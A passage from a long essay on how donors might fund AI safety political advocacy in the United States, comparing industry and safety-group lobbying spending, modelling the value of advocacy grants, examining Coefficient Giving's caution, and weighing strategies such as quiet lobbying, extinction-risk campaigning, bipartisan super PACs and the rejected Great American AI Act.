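- the Center for a New American Security
- GovAI, a research centre on AI governance
- the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism

The writer accepted the correction. The true number could be even higher, since Coefficient describes the grants on the page as "featured" and may not list them all.

A narrower version of the claim still holds. None of the eight grants appears to have gone to a 501(c)(4), and the only such grant the writer found went to Americans for Responsible Innovation in 2024. However, Coefficient's own 501(c)(4) employs lobbyists. Legis1, a service that summarises lobbying filings, lists two reports from it for the second quarter of 2026, each for $110,000. Neither report lists a subject, so the work may have been unrelated to AI.

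### How much each side spends on lobbying

The writer compared more than $100 million of industry lobbying in 2025 with the $310,000 that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent that year, and called the fund the biggest 501(c)(4) in AI safety. The ratio is more than 300 to one, but the industry figure is too high for this comparison and the safety figure is too low.

Estimates of industry lobbying count different things. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) adds up what lobbyists earned for AI-related work from any client. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026), the source of the $100 million figure, covers the entire lobbying budgets of large technology companies. *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), from the campaign group Issue One, also covers entire budgets and includes trade associations. *Boom in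 Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, covers three companies.

Among AI safety groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) reported its spending to the Senate, and Legis1 has added up the spending in the Center for AI Policy's filings.

| Who spent the money | Period | Federal lobbying | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clients with an interest in AI (Bloomberg Government) | 2025 | almost $130 million | AI |
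| Largest technology and AI companies (*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*) | 2025 | more than $100 million | All |
| Eleven companies and their trade associations (Issue One) | January–June 2026 | $41.8 million | All |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia (POGO) | July–September 2026 | about $7.5 million | All |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 2025 | about $310,000 | All |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | July–September 2024 | $230,000 | Mostly AI |
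| Center for AI Policy (Legis1) | 2024 to mid-2025 | about $532,000 | AI |

The companies' lobbying budgets cover many subjects besides AI. Meta, which had the largest at $26.3 million in 2025, also lobbies on children's online safety. Bloomberg Government's figure covers only AI, but it includes clients on both sides of the argument, among them music-industry groups that are worried about AI.

Another safety group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, probably outspent the Action Fund. It spent $230,000 in one quarter of 2024, a rate of $920,000 a year. It described the work in its filing as the "responsible governance of artificial intelligence", and its lobbyists included former aides to Senators Amy Klobuchar and Joe Manchin.

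The three companies that POGO studied offer a fairer comparison. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in the first nine months of 2026, when they spent about $2 million a month. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Action Fund together spent about $100,000 a month at the rates they reported, so the companies outspent them by about 20 to one. This ratio is rough because the years don't match and the safety total omits smaller groups.

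Anthropic complicates even this comparison because it lobbies partly for safety standards. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) put its spending at more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, against $3.1 million in all of 2025. Counting all of that as safety lobbying would lower the ratio to about two to one. But Anthropic also lobbied on defence procurement and AI in health care, and the comparison leaves out Meta, which spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Independent safety groups are heavily outspent on any reasonable count, though by much less than 300 to one.

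Green-Lowe's advocates are also outnumbered. More than 3,500 federal lobbyists, a quarter of the total, worked on AI in 2025, according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026). That is about 60 for each advocate, but many of these lobbyists will have spent only a little of their time on AI, and some had clients who wanted more regulation. Issue One counted 324 lobbyists working for six large companies in the second quarter of 2026, or about six for each advocate.

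Industry spending is still rising. Lobbyists' income from AI work was 36 per cent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and more than 100 organisations hired lobbyists for the first time, according to *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026).

Groups that favour AI safeguards have also raised more money since the writer made the comparison. Public First Action had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026, a quarter of it from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Its organisers credited anger at the super PACs that were attacking supporters of regulation. By September, AI companies and their executives had given more than $180 million, including Anthropic's gifts, to super PACs and groups that don't disclose their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The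 AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Some donors now pay a great deal for political work on AI safety, but the small groups that lobby Congress all year still look short of money.

### A simple model of an advocacy grant

Even a large spending gap doesn't establish that the next grant would do any good. A donor also has to consider whether the campaign could change the result, and whether the law it supports is a good one. Green-Lowe's Q × P formula captures the first point but makes it easy to forget that a law can do harm. A slightly longer formula allows for that:

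value = p × (q × g − (1 − q) × h) − r

- p is the added chance that the policy passes because of the grant.
- q is the chance that the policy is good.
- g is the benefit if it is good.
- h is the harm if it is bad.
- r is the cost of any backlash the campaign provokes.

Suppose a grant raises the chance of passing a testing law by one percentage point (p = 0.01), a good law has a benefit of 1, and a bad law has a harm of 0.5. If the donor is 70 per cent confident that the law is good, the part in brackets is 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55, so before backlash the grant is worth 0.0055. At 40 per cent confidence, the part in brackets is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, and the grant is worth 0.001.

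These numbers and the others in the table are illustrative. The table also shows what happens if the campaign makes enemies and this causes a loss of 0.002.

| Chance that the policy is good (q) | Added chance that it passes (p) | Value before backlash | Value after a backlash cost of 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1% | 0.0055 | 0.0035 |
| 0.4 | 1% | 0.001 | −0.001 |
| 0.7 | 0.1% | 0.00055 | −0.00145 |

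With no backlash, the grant has positive value if q is above one third. With a backlash cost of 0.002, q has to be above about 0.47. In the last row, the donor is right about the policy but funds a campaign that is very unlikely to affect the vote. That grant also does harm, because it provokes the same backlash and gains almost nothing.

The shortage of advocacy money affects only p in this formula, and it could raise or lower p. If the side that spends more on lobbying usually wins, an extra $1 million against $130 million will do little. If the main obstacle is that congressional aides have 20 minutes to understand a proposal, as Green-Lowe thinks, a few good lobbyists could make a real difference however much the industry spends. His account of Congress therefore supports funding advocacy much better than the spending comparison does.

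The formula also helps compare advocacy with policy research, which can raise q. Suppose a research grant of the same size would improve a law's design enough to raise q from 0.7 to 0.8. If the law passes, the improvement is worth 0.1 × (g + h), or 0.15. If the law has a 2 per cent chance of passing, the research is worth 0.003, a little over half as much as the advocacy grant in the first row. If the law has a 20 per cent chance, the research is worth 0.03, more than five times as much as that advocacy grant.

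Green-Lowe's case is therefore strongest when Congress is unlikely to pass anything. In 2025 he wrote that he saw no credible effort in Congress to pass the laws he wanted. POGO reported that by October 2026 members had introduced at least 99 AI bills, about half of them meant to reduce harms. Most bills never become law, but good drafting matters more when a bill is more likely to pass. Green-Lowe himself ranks drafting as the kind of research closest to advocacy.

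### Charities that do advocacy

Donors who accept the case still have to choose whom to fund. The earlier essay urged them to move money from charities to 501(c)(4)s. Michael Dickens, who publishes detailed accounts of where he donates and why, agreed with much of the argument but objected that whether an organisation does research or advocacy matters more than its legal form.

He pointed out that several charities mainly do advocacy, including PauseAI's American and global branches, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Palisade. He thinks all of them are short of money except perhaps the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In his view, most large funders avoid funding advocacy about extinction risk, whatever kind of organisation does it, with Tallinn's fund among the few exceptions. He is unsure whether lobbying is worth more than the other forms of advocacy that charities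 can do.

The writer agreed that the kind of work matters more than legal form, but said that legal form affects who else will give. Most foundations, donor-advised funds and matching schemes will not support a 501(c)(4), so a gift to a 501(c)(4) is less likely to replace money others would have given. Dickens conceded the legal disadvantage but doubted that it explained much of the shortage, since the charities he named could take foundation money and were mostly not getting it.

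If Dickens is right, some donors can support advocacy without losing their tax deduction. The donor in the earlier tax example could give $1 million to a campaigning charity for the same personal cost as giving $658,750 to a 501(c)(4). A charity with a $1 million budget may spend up to $175,000 on lobbying if it chooses the fixed limit, and can spend the rest telling the public and officials about the dangers of AI. A donor would therefore get more public campaigning from the charity but more direct lobbying from the 501(c)(4), which could spend the whole $658,750 on lobbyists asking for votes on a bill.

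## The case for caution

Coefficient Giving could legally fund far more political advocacy than it does. Its staff and main donors have given their reasons mostly in short statements and in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good with one's money and career. Critics have offered other explanations, some of which the funders reject.

### What the funders have said

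Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Coefficient's US AI policy grants until 2026, thinks the leading AI companies need substantial regulation. He has written that groups Coefficient backs regularly propose policies that almost all of those companies oppose. But his team spent almost no time promoting particular policies itself. It preferred to support many people who develop and debate policies and often disagree. He said this was because the team was uncertain how large the danger from AI is, which dangers matter most, when they might arrive and what would reduce them. Most of the money therefore went to training people and to research.

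He also doubts how much public campaigning can achieve. In *lukeprog's Quick takes*, a series of his forum posts, he wrote that most concrete progress comes from "dozens of people toiling away mostly behind-the-scenes for years". His examples were the network of government AI safety institutes, the European Union's draft code of practice for general-purpose AI, AI companies' safety policies, and export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Yet he called the lack of political will the greatest barrier to reducing the risk, and he wants people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone to say so loudly and repeatedly. These are his personal views, since Coefficient has no single institutional view.

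In 2024, Good Ventures gave a more practical reason for limiting its grants. It had grown quickly, and each new area took up its leaders' time and energy. It announced that it would leave a handful of areas that made up less than 5 per cent of its annual giving and less than 10 per cent of any one programme, and it did not mention politics. It said that the decision did not reflect the value of the work, and that it was very likely giving up significant opportunities, which it hoped other donors would take.

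Moskovitz went further in the comments under Berger's forum post about the decision, *An update from Good Ventures*. He wrote that a grant uses up his energy, attention, political influence and capacity for stress as well as money, and that these are "more finite than capital". He would accept such burdens for work he strongly believed in, and gave the example of his anxiety about retribution for the couple's national political work, which he described as arguably outside effective altruism. He was no longer willing to accept them for areas where he had less conviction, such as insect welfare.

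None of these statements is an argument for AI safety donors to stay out of politics. The clearest political limit concerned conservative groups. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, though he said the boundaries were fuzzy and might shift.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, described a broader withdrawal in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (2025). He had just helped assess applications to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and he reported that Good Ventures had stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, including the Foundation for American Innovation. Grant records support that example. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) gave the foundation $552,500 under the title *Foundation for American Innovation AI Safety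 Policy Advocacy*, and later $423,500 under the title *Foundation for American Innovation Exit Grant*. Both grants were for policy research and advocacy on AI safety, so the funder's objection cannot have been to advocacy as such.

Good Ventures has since relaxed this limit. Berger wrote on 1 October 2025 that it would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, case by case. He did not expect this to change much in practice, because Coefficient was already sending such proposals to other donors. Some limit remained, since Coefficient made its remark to new donors about conservative groups a day later.

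### What critics have inferred

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong, thinks the main cause was Moskovitz's concern for his reputation. Habryka had a personal stake, because Lightcone lost access to Good Ventures money in the 2024 changes. According to *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, a podcast episode whose hosts describe it as fairly one-sided, he believes this concern began to restrict what Open Philanthropy could fund around mid-2023 or early 2024. He says a project had to be obviously safe for Good Ventures' reputation, because staff had too little contact with the donors to argue for exceptions.

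Moskovitz rejected this as too narrow. He withdrew one comment after readers took it to mean that bad publicity was his main concern, and asked people to quote him instead of paraphrasing. He put more weight on responsibility. He did not want to discover that he had paid to give a platform to "somebody I personally loathe", and he no longer trusted his own or Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to prevent it.

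The Counterfactual similarly suggests that reputation makes Coefficient wary of 501(c)(4)s, and that Americans for Responsible Innovation may have been acceptable because it is bipartisan. This is plausible, since Moskovitz counted reputation among his costs and Muehlhauser has stressed that nearly all of Coefficient's US policy work is nonpartisan or bipartisan. But neither man gave reputation as a reason to avoid 501(c)(4)s.

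### How one funder's politics can affect its grantees

Todd estimated that Good Ventures supplied more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety. If such a funder became known for attacking one party's candidates, that party's officials might distrust any researcher whose salary the funder paid, including those who had never taken a political position and had no say in the funder's decision.

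The same political campaign can be a good gift for a small donor and a bad one for Coefficient, because a large funder has more other grants that the campaign could harm. For example, a $10 million campaign might make officials a little less willing to listen to the funder's grantees, so that the funder's other grants do 1 per cent less good (an invented figure). If those grants total $1 billion a year, the loss is worth $10 million, as much as the campaign cost. If they total $20 million, the loss is only $200,000.

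Some policy groups already worry about who funds them. Todd reported that many think tanks outside the United States, probably more than 20 by then, did not want to appear to be influenced by an American organisation. Coefficient Giving says many of its strongest grantees want less than half of their money to come from any one source.

Moskovitz's experience suggests that keeping a distance from grantees' political choices does little to protect a funder from blame. In 2019 he and his wife funded a group for work that had nothing to do with Chesa Boudin, later San Francisco's district attorney. The group went on to support Boudin, and many people in the city blamed the couple for backing a controversial prosecutor, though Moskovitz had not voted for him. When Moskovitz proposed funding an independent body that would choose its own grantees, his team told him that critics would still hold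 him responsible for its choices.

The Boudin case both supports and weakens the argument for caution. Moskovitz was blamed for a grant that had nothing to do with the election, so refusing to fund campaigns would not have spared him. If opponents of AI regulation will attack Coefficient's researchers whatever it funds, political giving does less additional harm than the example above assumes. How much it does depends on why critics attack safety funders.

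### Why political mistakes can last

A failed political campaign can leave its cause worse off, whereas a failed research grant usually wastes the money and some researchers' time, and another team can attempt the same question later. A senator whom safety groups attacked may refuse to meet them for years, and if voters come to see AI safety as one party's issue, it may be hard to persuade the other party to take it up again. A badly designed law may also stay in force for a long time, because Congress rarely finds time to revise the laws it has passed.

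Such associations can persist even after donors try to correct them. Moskovitz and Tuna responded to the Boudin story with a statement explaining what their grant had been for, but Moskovitz thought it helped a little without substantially changing people's view.

Waiting can have lasting effects too. If Congress passes a weak federal law that overrides stronger state ones, safety groups that held back to protect their reputations may have to live with it for a decade. The effects of some research are also hard to undo, as when a safety technique makes AI more useful and so speeds up its development. Political mistakes are therefore harder to reverse than research mistakes, but by less than it first appears. The difference matters most for election spending and public attacks, since a quiet briefing that goes badly does little lasting harm.

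### When the most optimistic donor decides

Another argument for caution is the "unilateralist's curse", which the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described in 2016. When several well-intentioned people can each take the same action alone, whoever views it most favourably is likely to take it, even if that view is mistaken.

Suppose ten donors each consider paying for advertisements against a senator who is undecided on an AI bill. The advertisements would do harm by turning the senator against the bill. Nine donors see this, but the tenth thinks the campaign would help and pays for it, so it goes ahead even though the other nine judged it correctly.

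The risk that someone funds a harmful campaign grows with the number of donors judging it separately. Suppose the campaign's true value is −1, and each donor's estimate contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1, so that about two-thirds of estimates fall between −2 and 0. A donor who pays whenever the estimate is above zero will fund the campaign about 16 per cent of the time. With ten donors judging separately, the chance that at least one pays is 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or about 82 per cent. The table compares this with a good campaign, whose true value is +1.

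| Number of donors | Estimate each needs before paying | Chance that someone funds the harmful campaign | Chance that someone funds the good campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 0 | 16% | 84% |
| 5 | above 0 | 58% | almost 100% |
| 10 | above 0 | 82% | almost 100% |
| 10 | above 1.12 | 16% | 99.8% |

Bostrom and his colleagues suggest that people in this position should first discuss the decision with one another, or defer to the group instead of relying on their own estimate. The last row shows a stricter rule, under which each of the ten donors pays only when their estimate is above 1.12. They then fund the harmful campaign no more often than a single donor would, and still fund nearly every good one. Each donor therefore has good reason to want strong evidence before acting alone, but the curse is a poor reason to leave political decisions to one large funder.

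The calculation assumes that donors make their errors independently, but AI safety donors talk to one another, read the same essays and often ask the same people for advice. If they all shared the same error, ten donors would behave like one, which would remove the curse but also the advantage of having ten separate judgements.

The curse also applies only to actions that one donor can take alone and whose harms fall on others. Bankman-Fried's giving fits this description. Moskovitz complained that after FTX collapsed, outsiders treated him as "just another 'adherent of SBF's worldview'", though he did not control Bankman-Fried's money. A donor who pays a lobbyist to explain an existing bill to an aide creates much less risk for others.

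### Having people and ideas ready

Cautious funders can also argue that their grants already prepare for political change. In his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, based largely on interviews with people working on US health and transport policy, the political scientist John Kingdon found that officials come to recognise problems, specialists develop solutions and the political mood changes, all largely independently of one another. A major new law becomes possible when the three come together, perhaps after a disaster or an election. Kingdon called this a policy window, and it often closes quickly.

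Suppose an AI system helps someone shut down a city's water supply. Congress might want a bill within weeks, too little time to work out from scratch how to test AI models for dangerous abilities. Its staff would turn to existing proposals and to experts they already trusted. A fellowship that placed one of those experts in a Senate office three years earlier might matter more than an advertising campaign.

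Caleb Watney made a similar point when he became Coefficient Giving's first managing director of public policy in July 2026. In its announcement, *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), he said that philanthropy should make sure there are "well-vetted ideas on the shelf" and thoughtful people to debate them. Muehlhauser's list of behind-the-scenes successes offers some support for this, although he chose the examples himself from the kind of work he was funding.

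However, Kingdon's theory does not favour research over advocacy. He also described policy entrepreneurs, people who spend years promoting an idea so that officials already know it and accept it when a window opens. Green-Lowe's lobbyists were trying to do this. The window may already be open, given how many AI bills members of Congress have introduced.

### What Coefficient does pay for

Coefficient's policy grants include some explicit advocacy, such as $3 million over two years for Americans for Responsible Innovation. The grant page, *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support*, describes the recipient as an advocacy organisation. Impala, a database of nonprofits, lists the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, Coefficient's own 501(c)(4), among the group's funders in 2024. Open Philanthropy also recommended $3 million over two years for the Center for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit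 that promotes AI issues, develops policy and runs educational programmes (*Center for Responsible Innovation General Support*).

Smaller grants went to similar work abroad. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists $461,069 for Training for Good's operating costs and its fellowship in European technology policy. It also lists a grant to Good Ancestors Policy, an Australian group, for "Global Catastrophic Risks Advocacy". In Washington, Good Ventures funds the Horizon fellowships, which place technology experts in government offices and think tanks. Muehlhauser cited the fellows as evidence that its grantees regularly work with Republicans.

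Coefficient evidently does not extend its caution about politics to research. The two $3 million grants, the two to the Foundation for American Innovation and the one to Training for Good come to about $7.4 million. By comparison, in 2026 Coefficient approved $160 million for a single new organisation, Resolution, which will research how to align AI systems with human intentions. It also approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute that encourages mathematicians to work on AI safety, 12 days after first speaking to him.

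Coefficient is bolder about politics in fields other than AI. According to Kindora's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*, a profile of the 501(c)(4), the fund has supported ballot initiative work in California and housing advocacy in New York State, so Coefficient can run an organised programme of political grants when it wants to. The profile does not show whether the donors consider AI more politically dangerous than housing or know less about which AI laws to support.

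Coefficient is building more capacity in Washington. Watney oversees its US AI policy grants and government relations, and by July he was hiring what Coefficient called "policy entrepreneurs" as well as grantmakers. This hiring suggests that Coefficient expects to do more than commission research.

### What caution costs

Caution makes most sense for a funder that can wait, and Coefficient Giving no longer believes that it can. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) explains that AI powerful enough to transform society may arrive within a few years, and that because grantees take time to grow, they gain more from money now than from money in two years. Coefficient used this argument to justify raising its commitments to technical safety, security and training from $168 million in 2024 to more than $1 billion in 2026. The same reasoning applies to lobbying groups,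 which need time to get to know legislators.

Tuna, one of the donors, has made a similar point about lead poisoning. She told Stanford PACS that she regretted the years lost before Coefficient increased its work on the problem, and added, "Uncertainty doesn't have to mean inaction." The comparison with AI policy is imperfect because reducing lead exposure is very unlikely to do harm, whereas a badly chosen AI law could.

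A reputation for neutrality also has value only if someone eventually uses it. If both parties trust Coefficient's grantees, but the grantees never ask either party to vote for anything, that trust changes no laws. Coefficient could answer that it is saving its influence for the most important bill. It would then need to explain which bill that would be, or at least how it would recognise it, and it has not done so publicly.

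Coefficient's own answer relies heavily on other funders, who it has said "can correct our blind spots and make new bets". It also estimates that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety. Part of that gap exists because some groups benefit from having varied funders. Another part exists because Good Ventures declines good opportunities, and the size of that part is a rough measure of how much good is lost because of its limits.

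People disagree about whether other donors fill the gap. Muehlhauser said that right-of-centre AI policy groups had consistently found money, but that promising projects were scarce even after years of searching. One commenter replied that founders had little reason to start such groups once they knew that the largest funder was unlikely to support them. Both could be true, since a lack of funding can discourage people from starting projects that donors would have supported.

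*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that super PACs favouring AI safety or populist limits on AI had spent $44.4 million by 6 November 2026. Good Ventures' caution did not prevent other donors from funding this spending, and could not ensure that the money was used wisely.

Donors who want to make up for Coefficient's caution may still rely on its advice. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a forum post seeking recruits for Coefficient, dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, but very few advisers can find and assess projects for them. Coefficient employs some of those advisers. New donors are more likely to correct its blind spots if they also hire people who disagree with it.

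## The case for funding only some kinds of political work

Donors who decide to fund political work still have to choose among groups that use at least four different strategies and sometimes work against each other.

### Quiet lobbying for moderate bills

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Americans for Responsible Innovation mostly ask Congress for measures that members of both parties could support. The Action Fund's priorities are keeping America's lead over China in chipmaking, enforcing export controls, preventing people from using AI to cause harm, and international cooperation. In 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation and two other groups asked congressional leaders to add a "human in the loop" rule for autonomous weapons to the defence bill, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so a rule attached to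 it has a better chance of becoming law than a separate bill.

Tallinn's fund supports the Action Fund, and Coefficient Giving has supported Americans for Responsible Innovation. The case for this strategy is that modest requests give opponents little to attack, and an aide who trusts a lobbyist on a small matter may listen on a larger one. But modest laws may not reduce the worst dangers. Export controls, for instance, do not stop an American company from building a system it cannot control.

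### Open campaigning on extinction risk

ControlAI tells lawmakers directly that AI could cause human extinction. It has briefed more than 250 of them in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany, and has worked with popular video makers to reach the public. It accepts only gifts of $100,000 or more, which rules out most individual donors. Dickens calls it his favourite lobbying group, partly because it writes a lot about its work.

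PauseAI organises volunteers who want an international treaty to pause AI development. At its 2026 conference, they made signs, trained in lobbying, held meetings and protested, according to *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, a sympathetic attendee's account. PauseAI also tries to shift the Overton window, the range of policies people consider acceptable. Tallinn's fund is one of the few large funders of this kind of work.

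Supporters of open campaigning think politicians will not agree to anything as drastic as a pause unless someone explains why it might be necessary. Lawmakers may now be more willing to listen. After the midterms, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (*Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, 2026) wrote that Congress might seriously consider a ban on superintelligence. They attributed this change mainly to voters' anger about data centres, the economy and corruption, so it is weak evidence that campaigns about extinction worked.

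### Backing candidates of both parties

Axios reported that, of the three super PACs tied to Public First Action, one supports Republicans, one supports Democrats and one supports both. Anthropic's gifts to the group cannot pay for elections, but the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the bipartisan super PAC, according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*.

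The strategy is based on the Senate's rules, under which most bills need 60 votes. The day after the midterms, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Democrats might end up with 56 seats. Even then, an AI law would need at least four Republican votes. However, Gage reports that most of the Republicans the network backed lost.

Some of its donors are also anonymous, because a super PAC that receives money from a 501(c)(4) only has to name the 501(c)(4), not the people who gave to it. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* found that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs, and called this ironic because the group wants AI companies to be more transparent.

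### Making industry money a liability

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together want candidates to fear taking the AI industry's money. Guardrails draws on AI company employees and two unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy run Tomorrow Together. Gage lists Democratic Party donors among the backers of this strategy.

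If voters punish candidates for taking industry money, candidates will refuse it, and safety donors will not need to match the industry's spending. For that to happen, voters would have to know about the money and care about it. Every general-election candidate the two groups opposed lost, but most were Republicans in a very good year for Democrats.

Some Democrats told Curi that Guardrails could help elect Republicans who are less willing to regulate AI, because it also opposes some Democrats. Thomas, Guardrails' director, wants Democrats to take up the issue "boldly", whereas Public First wants it to be bipartisan. A donor who funds both groups may be supporting conflicting efforts, because Guardrails could make AI safety a Democratic cause.

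The groups' goals differ too. Gage classes Guardrails and Tomorrow Together as populists, who think the main problem is who controls AI rather than the technology itself. A donor worried about extinction might help them win an election and then disagree with them about what laws to pass. If they do make AI money a liability for candidates, that could also hurt those backed by Public First, since much of its money comes from Anthropic and its employees.

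### Are candidates worth five times as much?

In October 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors on AI politics, wrote that some gifts to politicians and PACs "seem 5x as impactful as the best c4s", meaning 501(c)(4) lobbying groups. He was replying to a forum post by Eevee (2025), *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?*, and also recommended two such groups, the AI Policy Network and the Secure AI Project. He invited US permanent residents to message him privately if they had at least $20,000 to give.

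He published no calculation and named no candidates, so outsiders cannot tell whether the figure comes from a model or is a guess. Other advisers are also discreet. In the comments on *Coming Around to Political Donations*, a reader asked why a form for receiving recommendations required a phone number and a professional reference. This discretion makes some sense, since opponents could use a public list of favoured candidates in attack advertisements. Eric Neyman, by contrast, publicly argued for supporting Alex Bores, who later lost his primary.

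Suppose, for illustration, that $100,000 given to the best 501(c)(4) raises the chance of a good law by 0.1 percentage points. For the estimate to hold, the same sum given to candidates would have to raise it by 0.5 points. If electing a candidate would make the law 5 points more likely, the money would have to raise that candidate's chance of winning by 10 points. If it would make the law only 1 point more likely, the money would have to raise the chance of winning by 50 points, which is very unlikely. The estimate is therefore most plausible for close races with little money in them, and for candidates who would write bills and persuade colleagues as well as vote.

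Direct gifts to candidates also buy more advertising per dollar than super PAC money, because broadcasters must give candidates their lowest rates shortly before an election. Astral Codex Ten's *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds* attributes the unusual power of the pro-Israel group AIPAC to the difference between these gifts, which the law caps, and other political money.

Those caps also limit how far the estimate applies. At $7,000 per candidate for a primary and general election, $20,000 is almost enough to give three candidates the maximum, while $1 million would cover about 143. A donor giving that much would soon run out of promising candidates and have to turn to super PACs, where the fivefold advantage might not hold.

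If the estimate is right, taxes have little effect on the choice. For a donor giving appreciated shares, the capital gains tax on gifts to super PACs would cut a fivefold advantage per dollar to about 3.8 times. But the estimate dates from before most of the 2026 money arrived, and an extra dollar may do less in races that have since attracted millions.

### The deal that safety groups rejected

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have given the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year and required leading AI companies to disclose how they manage risks, much as laws in California and New York do. The companies would also have had to hire licensed outside auditors to judge whether they were doing enough to prevent catastrophes. In exchange, the bill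 would have preempted, or overridden, state laws on AI development for three years.

Safety groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI opposed it. Americans for Responsible Innovation also ran advertisements against Trahan. *The Flood* (Anton Leicht, 2026) reports that the advertisements attacked preemption without mentioning the safety rules, and that one closed with images of a vigil for dead children.

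Leicht, who writes about AI politics and liked the draft, thinks two earlier decisions left the groups unable to consider it on its merits. First, they bet that rising public concern would bring a better deal later. Second, in 2025 they joined child safety groups, unions and right-wing populists to defeat a proposed ban on state AI laws. That alliance was good at blocking bills, but most of its members would never accept preemption in return for rules about catastrophic risk.

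Leicht accepts that the bill would probably have failed anyway, and worries more about the next politician who wants to try a compromise. A legislator who cares about extreme risks but disagrees with the alliance on copyright or jobs may decide that proposing anything new will only bring attack ads. He fears that safety advocates will come to "act like three labor unions in a trenchcoat".

### Why the groups may have been right

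According to Leicht, the groups argued that no bill with preemption was acceptable and that this one showed the industry's influence. There were good reasons to reject it. Transformer, which called the draft the best AI safety bill yet, pointed out that its wording could also block some state child safety laws without an adequate federal replacement. The bill would have barred states from strengthening their own rules on frontier AI, the most advanced models, for three years. California, New York and Illinois had already passed such laws, while Congress had passed none.

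The published text also did not require companies to follow the auditors' recommendations. One of Trahan's aides told Transformer that the final version would, but some senior Republicans already thought the preemption clause was too narrow, so the groups could reasonably expect negotiations to broaden it.

Their alliance may also matter beyond one bill. Leicht himself takes seriously the argument that Democrats will lead on technology regulation and cannot win without unions and child safety groups. If the safety movement had given up those groups' state laws in June, it might have had little support when it next needed votes.

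The election has since strengthened the case for waiting. According to Newton's *The AI backlash needs a plan* (2026), Hashim thinks strong AI legislation is now much more likely and predicts a bill on frontier models will pass in early 2027. If Congress passes a stronger law without broad preemption, the groups will have been right to refuse.

Waiting still reduces the good a law does. Suppose the draft would have done half as much good as the law the groups want. If delay did not reduce that law's benefit, they should have waited if their chance of getting it was better than 50 per cent. If a year's delay would remove 30 per cent of the benefit, they would need a chance of more than about 71 per cent. Irwin and colleagues report an estimate by the evaluation group METR that AI's capabilities on well-specified tasks at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as in the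 period up to October 2025, so the loss from delay may be large.

The groups had good reasons to reject the bill, so rejecting it is weak evidence that they have lost the ability to compromise. The advertisements are stronger evidence, because supporters who heard only that preemption endangers children will be hard to persuade if a better bargain includes some preemption. The advertisements also complicate the choice for donors who prefer quiet lobbying, since the group that Coefficient funded in 2024 was attacking a Democratic negotiator two years later.

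### Funding more kinds of groups

Leicht proposes building more organisations, including ones that appeal to conservatives, pro-technology moderates and the populist left. He would welcome groups that call for a pause as well as groups that want strict rules for frontier AI and few rules for everything else. He advises future donors to write down their policy aims now and commit money early, because a new group needs time to hire experienced staff and test its messages. More groups would also make it harder for opponents to attack AI safety as the project of one small network.

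Newton's account of social media regulation suggests a danger in this plan. Congress held angry hearings for about four years after 2018 but never agreed on what "safe" meant, and passed almost nothing. If ten safety groups ask for ten different laws, legislators may find it easier to do nothing. Leicht thinks competition would help the field find a policy and a message that work, but groups could compete over messages while asking for the same few provisions.

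### Should development stop, or should the most responsible company lead?

The deepest split among safety donors is over what politics should achieve. In his essay *Against SURA* (31 October 2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines Plan A as a global pause, ideally lasting decades. Under Plan C, the race would continue, but the companies most concerned about safety would stay ahead of the others, pause together for as long as their lead allowed, and use that time to make their systems safe.

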